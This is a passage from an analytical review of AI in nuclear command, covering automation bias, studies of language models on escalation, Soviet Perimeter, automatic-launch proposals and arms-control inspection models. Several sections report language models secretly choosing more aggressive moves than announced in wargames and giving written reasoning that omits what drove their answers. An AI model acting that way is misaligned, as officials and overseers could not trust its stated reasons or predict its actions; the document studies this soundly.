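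When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses something because the machine didn't mention it. The students also made errors of commission, which means following the machine's advice when it is wrong. They did this about 65 percent of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted the advice and the students knew those instruments were always correct.

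Missile-warning officers may perform differently from students in a laboratory, but professional airline pilots whom the same researchers tested in a simulator also missed more than half the events that the automation failed to report. Experience alone does not seem to be enough to prevent such misses.

The best-known military cases involve the American Patriot air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the system, counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war, so these two mistakes made up 18 percent of them.

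On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the rules for recognising these missiles were too broad. The aircraft's electronic identification was also malfunctioning, and the Patriot crew lacked some of the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were under attack.

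The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, shot down on 2 April after a Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to order an attack. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, which the commander had not expected.

Training encouraged Patriot crews to trust the computer, but the crew that shot down the Tornado also had little other information to check the classification against, so too much trust does not fully explain both shootdowns. The Patriot did not use machine learning. Its engineers could in principle read every rule in the program, but the rules were still opaque to the people in the control van.

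People can also ignore a machine when it is right. Hays mentions the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of having too little time to deliberate. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The 2009 crash of an Air France airliner in the Atlantic, which Horowitz cites as automation bias, seems to be a poor example of it. The autopilot had switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots failed to respond to repeated stall warnings. Telling either crew to trust its machines less would not have helped, though better displays might have.

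In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to trust a machine too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how thoroughly they said the AI had been tested.

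People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

The result gives some support to training, although the researchers did not train anyone. People who already know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as being more comfortable with statistics. The participants were members of the public with little at stake. An experiment that randomly assigned real warning crews to different courses would show much better whether training works.

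### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz (2026) proposes that trust in a new technology changes in three stages. At first, people expect too much of it, and armed forces that adopt it are prone to automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, people trust it too little, even as it improves. Finally, with enough experience, their expectations match what it can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

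In nuclear command, an officer who trusts a program too much may accept a false alarm, while an officer who has lost faith in a good program may ignore its correct finding that an alarm is false. Horowitz's example of distrust is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though faster-loading rifles already worked well.

Horowitz calls the model notional and admits several exceptions. DVD players, for example, improved steadily without a period of wild expectations. An early accident might put an organisation off AI for years. A little too much distrust could even help in missile warning by protecting against automation bias.

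The experiment with Kahn does not confirm this sequence. The model puts overconfidence first, but the experiment found distrust among people with the least knowledge and overconfidence among those with slightly more. The two don't strictly conflict, because the experiment compared different people at one time, while the model follows a technology over many years.

To test the model, researchers would have to follow the same crews for years, record how often they accepted the program's advice when it was right and when it was wrong, and compare this with the program's measured reliability. If Horowitz is right, the crews should rely on the program too much at first, too little after visible failures, and about the right amount later. If their trust stayed too high, or jumped each time a contractor installed a new version, the model would not fit their behavior.

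Missile-warning crews may also never reach the last stage. People learn how far to trust weather forecasts by seeing the next day's weather. Warning crews have had only false alarms of a nuclear attack, and a crew that learned only from these would conclude that it should never believe an alarm. Simulated attacks can correct this, but the crew then learns how the program performs on simulations, which may be the same ones used to train it.

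### Asking language models about nuclear crises

Large language models can explain their recommendations in ordinary words, which makes them seem less opaque than other neural networks. Two 2026 studies tested such models on nuclear decisions. Both provide a lot of evidence about how aggressive the answers were, but less about whether the explanations can be trusted.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences about the danger it faced. They gave every prompt to eight models, five times per model, with the possible answers in random order, and collected 380,560 responses.

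In the escalation scenarios a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models often gave different answers to the same prompt:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
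| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Across all eight models, the five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Requiring all five to match is a demanding test, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would repeat it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time (0.85<sup>5</sup>). The researchers also used a setting that allows some randomness. Reducing it would probably make the answers more consistent, but it could also hide from an official how close the choice had been.

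The study has no human answers to compare with these, so we don't know whether a group of experts would agree more often. A model can also be consistent without being safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

The models' recommendations depended heavily on the country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31 percent of responses for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. But an official who asked about only one country could not tell from the answer how much the country's name had affected it.

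### Games between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and secretly chose its real one, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, and a random accident sometimes made a nuclear-level move more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew the change was unintended.

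At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. By Fisher's exact test, such an uneven split would happen by chance about three times in 1,000, though the test treats the appearances as independent, which isn't quite true because GPT-5.2 played one game against itself. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadlines may not be the only cause.

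These rates reflect the game as much as the models. A side gained territory by making a more aggressive move than its opponent, and won by gaining enough territory. GPT-5.2 was also tested in the benchmark, where every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers. The length of the games explains some of the difference, because a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn adds up to about 28 percent over 16 turns. But GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances, so the rules and scenarios probably mattered too. A government could not use either figure to predict how the model would behave inside its own command system.

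The gap between announcements and moves is more useful evidence about opacity. When the stakes were low, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, which included the first nuclear steps, its moves were more aggressive than its announcements 70 percent of the time. The other models had access to this record but did not adjust to it. A rival government could make the same mistake by expecting an AI-assisted opponent to behave in a major dispute as it had in minor ones.

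### Do the stated reasons predict the choice?

Payne had each model write its assessment and forecast before choosing a move, and passed both on to the next step. The model therefore could not choose first and invent the assessment afterwards. Some of the reasoning also matched later behaviour. Claude described a limit beyond which it would not escalate, and it never chose a full-scale nuclear attack.

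At other times the reasoning would have misled anyone who relied on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then, on the same turn, threatened a full-scale nuclear strike. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position accurately but did little about it. Gemini wrote that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack but still predicted that the opponent would hold back, and the opponent's next move ended in full-scale nuclear war.

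Even the record of that game is inconsistent. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser move and an accident turned it into full-scale war, but according to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose full-scale war itself. Investigators of a real crisis would need to know whether the escalation was deliberate or accidental.

The order in which a model writes its reasons and its move cannot show that one caused the other, since the earlier assessment might have little effect on the move. A stronger test would be to change the assessment before passing it on and check whether the move also changes. Researchers could also show people the reasoning alone and ask them to predict the move.

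For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to ordinary test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. A model's explanation can therefore sound complete but leave out what determined its answer.

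Models in the nuclear benchmark were also asked for a short reason with every answer, but the main analysis counts the answers without testing whether the reasons predict them. For about a quarter of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who read one persuasive argument for a nuclear threat would not know that the same model might argue against it if asked again.

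AI companies had replaced most of these versions by December 2026, and neither study covers the replacements. Newer models may well be more consistent or explain themselves more accurately, but their makers' general test scores can't show whether this is true in nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues add that the same model may behave differently once an organisation adds its own instructions, documents and tools. A government would therefore have to test the complete system its officers use, and retest it whenever the supplier changed the model.

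## Do openly announced automatic launch systems make war less likely?

A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can set up a system to launch its missiles in retaliation without them. Rivals who know about the system have less reason to attack the leadership. But the government also gives up some of its power to stop a launch, and a fault in the system could start the war the government wanted to prevent. The best-known example, the Soviet system Perimeter, is a poor test of whether announcing such a system makes war less likely, because the Soviet government kept it secret.

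### Perimeter, step by step

People often call Perimeter the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, applies that nickname to the whole Soviet approach to retaliating after an attack, and treats Perimeter as one of many radio systems that could carry the launch order. On this account, retaliation would work as follows:

1. Early-warning sensors report an attack, and the leadership sends a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it allows command posts to transmit a launch order later.
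2. Reserve command posts wait for the launch order from the central command post.
3. If a reserve post loses contact with the leadership and has firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it can issue the order itself.
4. Command missiles take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads, and broadcast the order as they fly across the country.
5. The surviving missiles in silos launch automatically, without any action by their crews. Later versions could also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

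The Soviets tested the system on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that the general staff sent part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site. The rocket flew within range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka in the Soviet far east.

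Blair wrote that once the general staff had activated the radio station, a small team only had to carry out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. His source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026).

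A Soviet memorandum supports Yarynich's account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, Soviet leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and officially told the adversary. The Soviet Union therefore considered an openly announced doomsday machine, but there is no documentary evidence that it ever used the automatic mode.

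Russia's current capability is less clear. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop and later upgrade Perimeter, has written in a veterans' newspaper that retaliation can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. An officer makes the final decision in the automated mode, while the automatic mode needs no further human decision once leaders have switched the system on and its conditions are met.

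Podvig thinks the option of automatic launch already existed in the 1980s and matters less than it seems. If an officer deep inside a mountain has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, connecting the light directly to the lock would not change much. But Podvig also describes a case in which human judgement helped. The command centre of the Soviet missile forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error. Those commanders were working in peacetime, though. An officer who had lost contact with Moscow and detected explosions would have much less reason to doubt a command.

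Podvig worries more about the first step, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to send the preliminary command. Computers already do part of this work, and a mistake there would remove one of the barriers to a launch.

Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that writers also disagree about whether Moscow ever fully deployed Perimeter. Khodorkovsky says it entered service in January 1985. In September 2026, journalists published a poster on the history of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, where construction began in 1982. Many news organisations reported the bunker's recent modernisation as the return of the Dead Hand. Podvig replies that Russia never switched the system off, and that a command post able to survive an attack is a normal part of a nuclear force.

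### Why build a deterrent and hide it?

American intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 test, but Blair says the test seemed unremarkable. If American officials did not know what they were watching, Perimeter could not have discouraged them from planning to attack the Soviet leadership.

Two of the people who worked on Perimeter, Yarynich and an official named Zheleznyakov, gave another purpose for it in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might launch too early in a crisis or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads".

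A leader who receives a doubtful warning may fear that waiting will make retaliation impossible. With Perimeter, the leader could send the preliminary command and wait, because the reserve command posts could still retaliate if the attack was real. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and therefore no launch.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a war by mistake would be exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Launching immediately guarantees retaliation, but if the leader waits, a real attack has a 90 percent chance of preventing it. If *q* is the probability that the warning is real, launching makes sense when 0.9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or *q* is above 53 percent. If Perimeter cut the 90 percent chance to 10 percent, launching would make sense only when *q* is above 91 percent.

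This benefit doesn't depend on publicity, since only the state's own leaders have to trust the system. Secrecy may even help, because an enemy who knows about the bunkers and command missiles can plan to attack them.

The evidence that this was the real purpose is weak. It comes mainly from the memories of people who built the system, and they had reason to describe it as a safeguard. Podvig says that the Soviet Union had planned since the early 1970s mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which fits their account. But *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* includes launch on warning in the main option of Soviet doctrine, so leaders may not have intended to wait. If Khodorkovsky's date is right, Perimeter also came too late to calm anyone during the alarms of 1983.

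Lowther and McGiffin (2019) claim in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that after the United States found out about Perimeter, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, Perimeter influenced American doctrine only once it was discovered. But the claim is hard to check, because Blair's article appeared two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, so American officials would have had to learn about the system privately before then.

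Russia is much more open about Perimeter now. The government newspaper published the journalists' findings about the bunker (Yesina, 2026, *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliation System*). The next day a military commentator told a state news service that the system would activate Russia's nuclear forces if an attack cut off the leadership, so nobody could escape retaliation by paralysing the government (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Expert Khodaryonok Explains the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System*). Rivals can learn from these statements that Perimeter exists, but they have to guess whether an officer would still have to approve the launch.

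### The case for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, think new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine takes about 15. They quote an engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies for the shrinking time to decide. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could place weapons close enough to its rivals to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope that they would negotiate. They see serious drawbacks in all three, and suggest that an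 AI system could detect an attack, choose a response the president has already approved and direct the forces to carry it out. They admit that AI often fails, and say their main concern is the time pressure rather than any particular solution.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how an automatic launch system might work. A newly elected president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response that best matched those earlier choices. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

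Having presidents work through their launch choices in peacetime has some attractions even for people who dislike automatic launch. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might have to decide in minutes without ever having practised. Peacetime preparation would help with that, and it does not require the automatic mode.

The American system's automatic mode is riskier than Perimeter in one important respect, because it would respond when it detected incoming weapons. Perimeter's conditions include evidence of an attack such as nuclear explosions, which a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds cannot produce. A false satellite alarm like Petrov's would therefore not have met Perimeter's conditions, but it might set off the American system if no other sensor contradicted it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, automated systems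 often lack the understanding of context that helped Petrov recognise the error.

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several differently designed algorithms check the data at each stage, and to bring in a person if the algorithms disagree. This would catch many errors, but not one that all the algorithms shared, perhaps because their data came through the same faulty computer. If the algorithms disagreed, the decision would go back to people who had only a few minutes to make it, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve.

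### Cheaper ways to buy time

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that the threat is much less new than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long route, so it gives leaders more warning. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo can threaten coastal cities and ports, but it cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines do endanger Washington, but they have for decades. Even a successful attack on the capital and the land-based missiles would leave American submarines at sea.

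O'Brien also doubts that a machine could understand a nuclear crisis. Champion Go programs can see every piece on the board, but an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy some of them once it began. If the designers made the system cautious enough to tolerate missing or misleading data, it might hesitate as much as the people it replaced.

O'Brien does support using AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody put the evidence together until January 1963. Software that connected such evidence could prevent a dangerous mistake without being able to launch anything.

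O'Brien suggests addressing the president's lack of time with more mobile command posts, backup communications, or sealed letters like those on British submarines. Refuelling the president's aircraft in flight would also give the president more hours in relative safety. These measures give a rival less reason to attack the leadership, which is the main benefit Lowther and McGiffin want, while keeping people in control of the launch. Finally, O'Brien objects on moral grounds that a computer should not make the launch decision because it cannot be held responsible for it.

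### Would an automatic threat frighten people more?

Most arguments about the Dead Hand concern a state that wants to deter an attack on itself. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether a state could also use automation to support aggression.

The argument that openly announced automatic launch systems make war less likely starts from an old weakness in nuclear threats: the other side may conclude that no sane leader would carry out a threat that would bring nuclear retaliation. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer may gain the same advantage, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer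 from launching.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

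The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
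| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat under Putin's control. Participants also read a sentence saying that a computer, or Putin in the other version, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the difference. In those studies, the effect on the public's willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

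Members of the public saw only one version of the threat, while the members of parliament saw both in random order. Comparing two answers from the same person makes it easier to detect a difference in a small sample, but seeing both versions may also have drawn attention to the automation. The nine-point drop equals about ten of the 117 members of parliament changing their answer.

Strangely, these politicians became less willing to defy Putin even though they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar technology, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence across the three studies "somewhat inconsistent", but each study gives some support to the idea that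 automation strengthens a threat.

### The same announcement can defend or coerce

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts Perimeter, which it calls fundamentally defensive, with the threat in the same researchers' experiment. A rival can avoid triggering Perimeter by not launching a nuclear attack, whereas NATO would have to abandon an ally to avoid triggering Putin's hypothetical system.

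Announcing an automatic launch system therefore doesn't necessarily make war less likely, because the effect depends on what triggers it. In the Estonia scenario, the aggressor benefits from being completely open about the system, because NATO would know the facts and might give way. This is a problem for the view that secrecy is what makes rivals dangerous to each other.

An automatic threat can also succeed more often and still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose NATO has a 45 percent chance of intervening when Putin controls the decision, and Putin would then carry out the threat 5 percent of the time. The chance of a nuclear attack is about 2 percent (0.45 × 0.05). If automation lowers the chance of intervention by nine points, to 36 percent, but the computer carries out the threat 90 percent of the time, the chance of an attack rises to about 32 percent. To keep the risk at its original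 level, automation would have to reduce the chance of intervention to 2.5 percent. Accidental launches would add to the danger.

Only the nine points come from the experiment, and they measure a fall in support among politicians, not in the chance of war. But the example shows why a survey about backing down cannot settle whether automatic systems prevent wars. A defensive system would do better in this calculation. A state that has just suffered a nuclear attack would probably retaliate anyway, so the main risk the system adds is a false alarm.

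The participants also knew that the system was on, while a real government would have to guess. Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy a weapon has. A leader could announce an automatic system, leave it off and hope for the same advantage. Knowing this, rivals might ignore the announcement, for the reason Fearon gives for doubting other claims about strength and resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a demonstration could help convince them, but it would be hard to prove that no hidden off switch remained.

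A real cabinet would also argue, consult allies and look for other choices, such as disabling the system or asking Putin to turn it off. The survey could not show what a real cabinet would decide, or whether Putin would dare to hand over control.

There has been one brief public warning of this kind, on 31 July 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, told President Trump to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. Trump soon ordered nuclear submarines to deploy, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*. He made no visible concession, but Medvedev's warning was much vaguer than the threat in the experiment.

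### Who would be tempted?

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with automation, which may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the centre of nuclear decisions. Russia, which relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. Horowitz thinks Pakistan, as well as North Korea, might be tempted by automation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* similarly argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not.

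North Korea has made a public threat of this type. Under a law it announced in September 2022, its forces must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law doesn't specify a machine, so it may refer to standing orders for commanders, like those some of the wargame teams gave.

The prediction also helps explain the US debate. Lowther and McGiffin want automation because they think the United States may soon be unable to guarantee retaliation, while O'Brien sees no need for it because he trusts the submarines to survive. If Horowitz is right, helping a state's forces survive an attack may do more to keep people in control than warning its leaders about the dangers of AI.

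Other motives could complicate this pattern. Dictators often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests that they might value a machine that cannot disobey an order to launch. But they also dislike giving up control, and a system that could start a nuclear war without them would be an extreme way of doing so. North Korea's leaders have reason to fear both a first strike and disloyal officers, so it would be hard to tell from the country's behaviour which motive mattered more.

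### Fewer people who can refuse

Automation also changes what happens when an order is wrong. Writing about armed forces in general, Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that officers and soldiers normally obey, but can question an order that makes no sense, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is clearly illegal. A bad order from the top may therefore not reach the whole force.

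Some air forces are already developing drones that follow directions from one crewed aircraft, replacing pilots who could have hesitated. Torges thinks this replacement of people could move up the chain of command until a few people, or one person, controlled most of the force through machines. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a faulty AI system would then need to take over only a few points of control instead of thousands, and the machines might carry out a disastrous order even if each worked perfectly.

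Perimeter already removes some people from the launch process, because it can launch the missiles in silos without their crews. The officers in the command post can still refuse to launch in automated mode, but not in automatic mode. But people who can refuse an order may also be able to break the rules, as the officers at Malmstrom did when they rigged their missiles in 1962. Removing people therefore protects against some kinds of unauthorised launch while making a mistaken or illegitimate order harder to stop.

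Torges looks to nuclear command for safeguards. Codes can prove that an order is genuine, and separate systems can limit how much of the force one compromised part can control. Leaders have good reason to accept both because they protect the leaders' authority. Torges expects much more resistance to a third kind, which requires a second person to approve an order or allows subordinates to reject it. In Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose the responses and decide when to switch on the automatic mode. After that, no one else would have to approve the launch unless the algorithms produced conflicting results.

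## Can a state reassure rivals without exposing its command system?

Outsiders cannot see whether a person or a computer controls a country's missiles. A government could try to reassure them by letting them look, but what they saw might also help them attack. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem with ordinary weapons for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models it mathematically.

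### When a promise not to arm can hold

In the model, country B may try to build new weapons, and country A would like it not to. A can reward B for holding back, for example by conceding more in a dispute between them, and can take the reward away if it catches B cheating. Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A has to rely on satellites and spies. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ<sub>c</sub>(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W*<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> − *V*<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>]

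The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| *k* | Cost of the attempt to B | 0.1 |
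| τ<sub>c</sub> | Chance that A detects an unfinished attempt without inspections | 0.1 or 0.4 |
| *W*<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> | What B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons | 10 |
| *V*<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> | What B gets if A catches it and the deal ends | 5 |
| *S* | What the deal saves the two countries together | 1 |

An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of improving its position by 5 in the next period. B's net expected gain from trying is therefore 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.1, or 0.375. B loses its reward if A detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns about the new weapons. If A detects 10 percent of unfinished attempts, B's expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1, or 0.18, which is less than the gain, so the deal fails. If A detects 40 percent, the expected loss is 0.44 and the deal holds. The gain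 and loss are equal when A detects about 33 percent.

The faster B can arm, the better A's monitoring has to be. If each attempt had a 15 percent chance of success instead of 10, and nothing else changed, A would have to detect about 58 percent of unfinished attempts.

### How inspections can undo the deal

Inspectors can raise the detection rate. If they learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always be enough to support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

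But inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δ*W*<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> − *k* + δ[λ*W*<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> + (1 − λ)*V*<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *W*<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to inspectors, and *V*<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup> is what B gets without a deal. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, which equals 20 when δ is 0.95.

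Suppose that in a conflict without inspections, A could expect to get 14 of the 20 and B could expect 5. The conflict would destroy the remaining 1, which a deal would save. B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, an option worth about 5.4. A deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 14.6 for A. If the inspectors' discoveries raise what A can expect from a conflict from 14 to 15, A will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this, so it never lets the inspectors in. In this example, a deal is impossible if the discoveries would improve A's prospects by more than about 0.6, or 3 percent of everything in dispute.

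A smaller advantage makes the deal harder to police. If the discoveries raised A's prospects to 14.5, A would insist on getting at least that much and would have less left with which to reward B. It would then have to detect 77 percent of unfinished attempts instead of 33. To do that, the inspectors would probably need more access, which could expose more secrets. (If their discoveries also reduced B's prospects in a conflict by 0.5, B would have more to fear from being caught, and 38 percent would be enough.)

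In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that, without a deal, a state in their model shuts inspectors out even when everybody knows it is arming. It does this to protect itself in a conflict, not to hide the weapons. A country's refusal to allow inspections is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something forbidden.

### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

American officials drew the wrong conclusion when Iraq resisted weapons inspections. Saddam Hussein's government had often obstructed inspectors, but it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a study by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam resisted because he feared being overthrown or killed. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also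 lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In recordings of his meetings, officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Coe and Vaynman think that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is harder to accept, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found other reasons to invade.

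Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, and checking the factories would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of military supplies, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that even friendly France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

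Cold War talks in 1964 on freezing the number of nuclear weapons failed, but a similar negotiation, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles from space. Satellites were not enough for the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, because those missiles moved around on vehicles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own secret factories. Negotiators settled for much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

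Soviet leaders had concluded that their armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This is a reason for some caution about the evidence, because Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspections largely from what officials said, and officials who dislike a deal can exaggerate the danger. The INF case is fairly convincing because a safer method of inspection came before the agreement. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the United States, had also come to power between the two rounds of talks.

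### What changes when the subject is a command system

The model is about building weapons, so applying it to command systems extends it. A state might cheat by removing a safeguard from its command system or connecting a computer to the launch equipment. Either could be quicker than building a missile and impossible to see from space.

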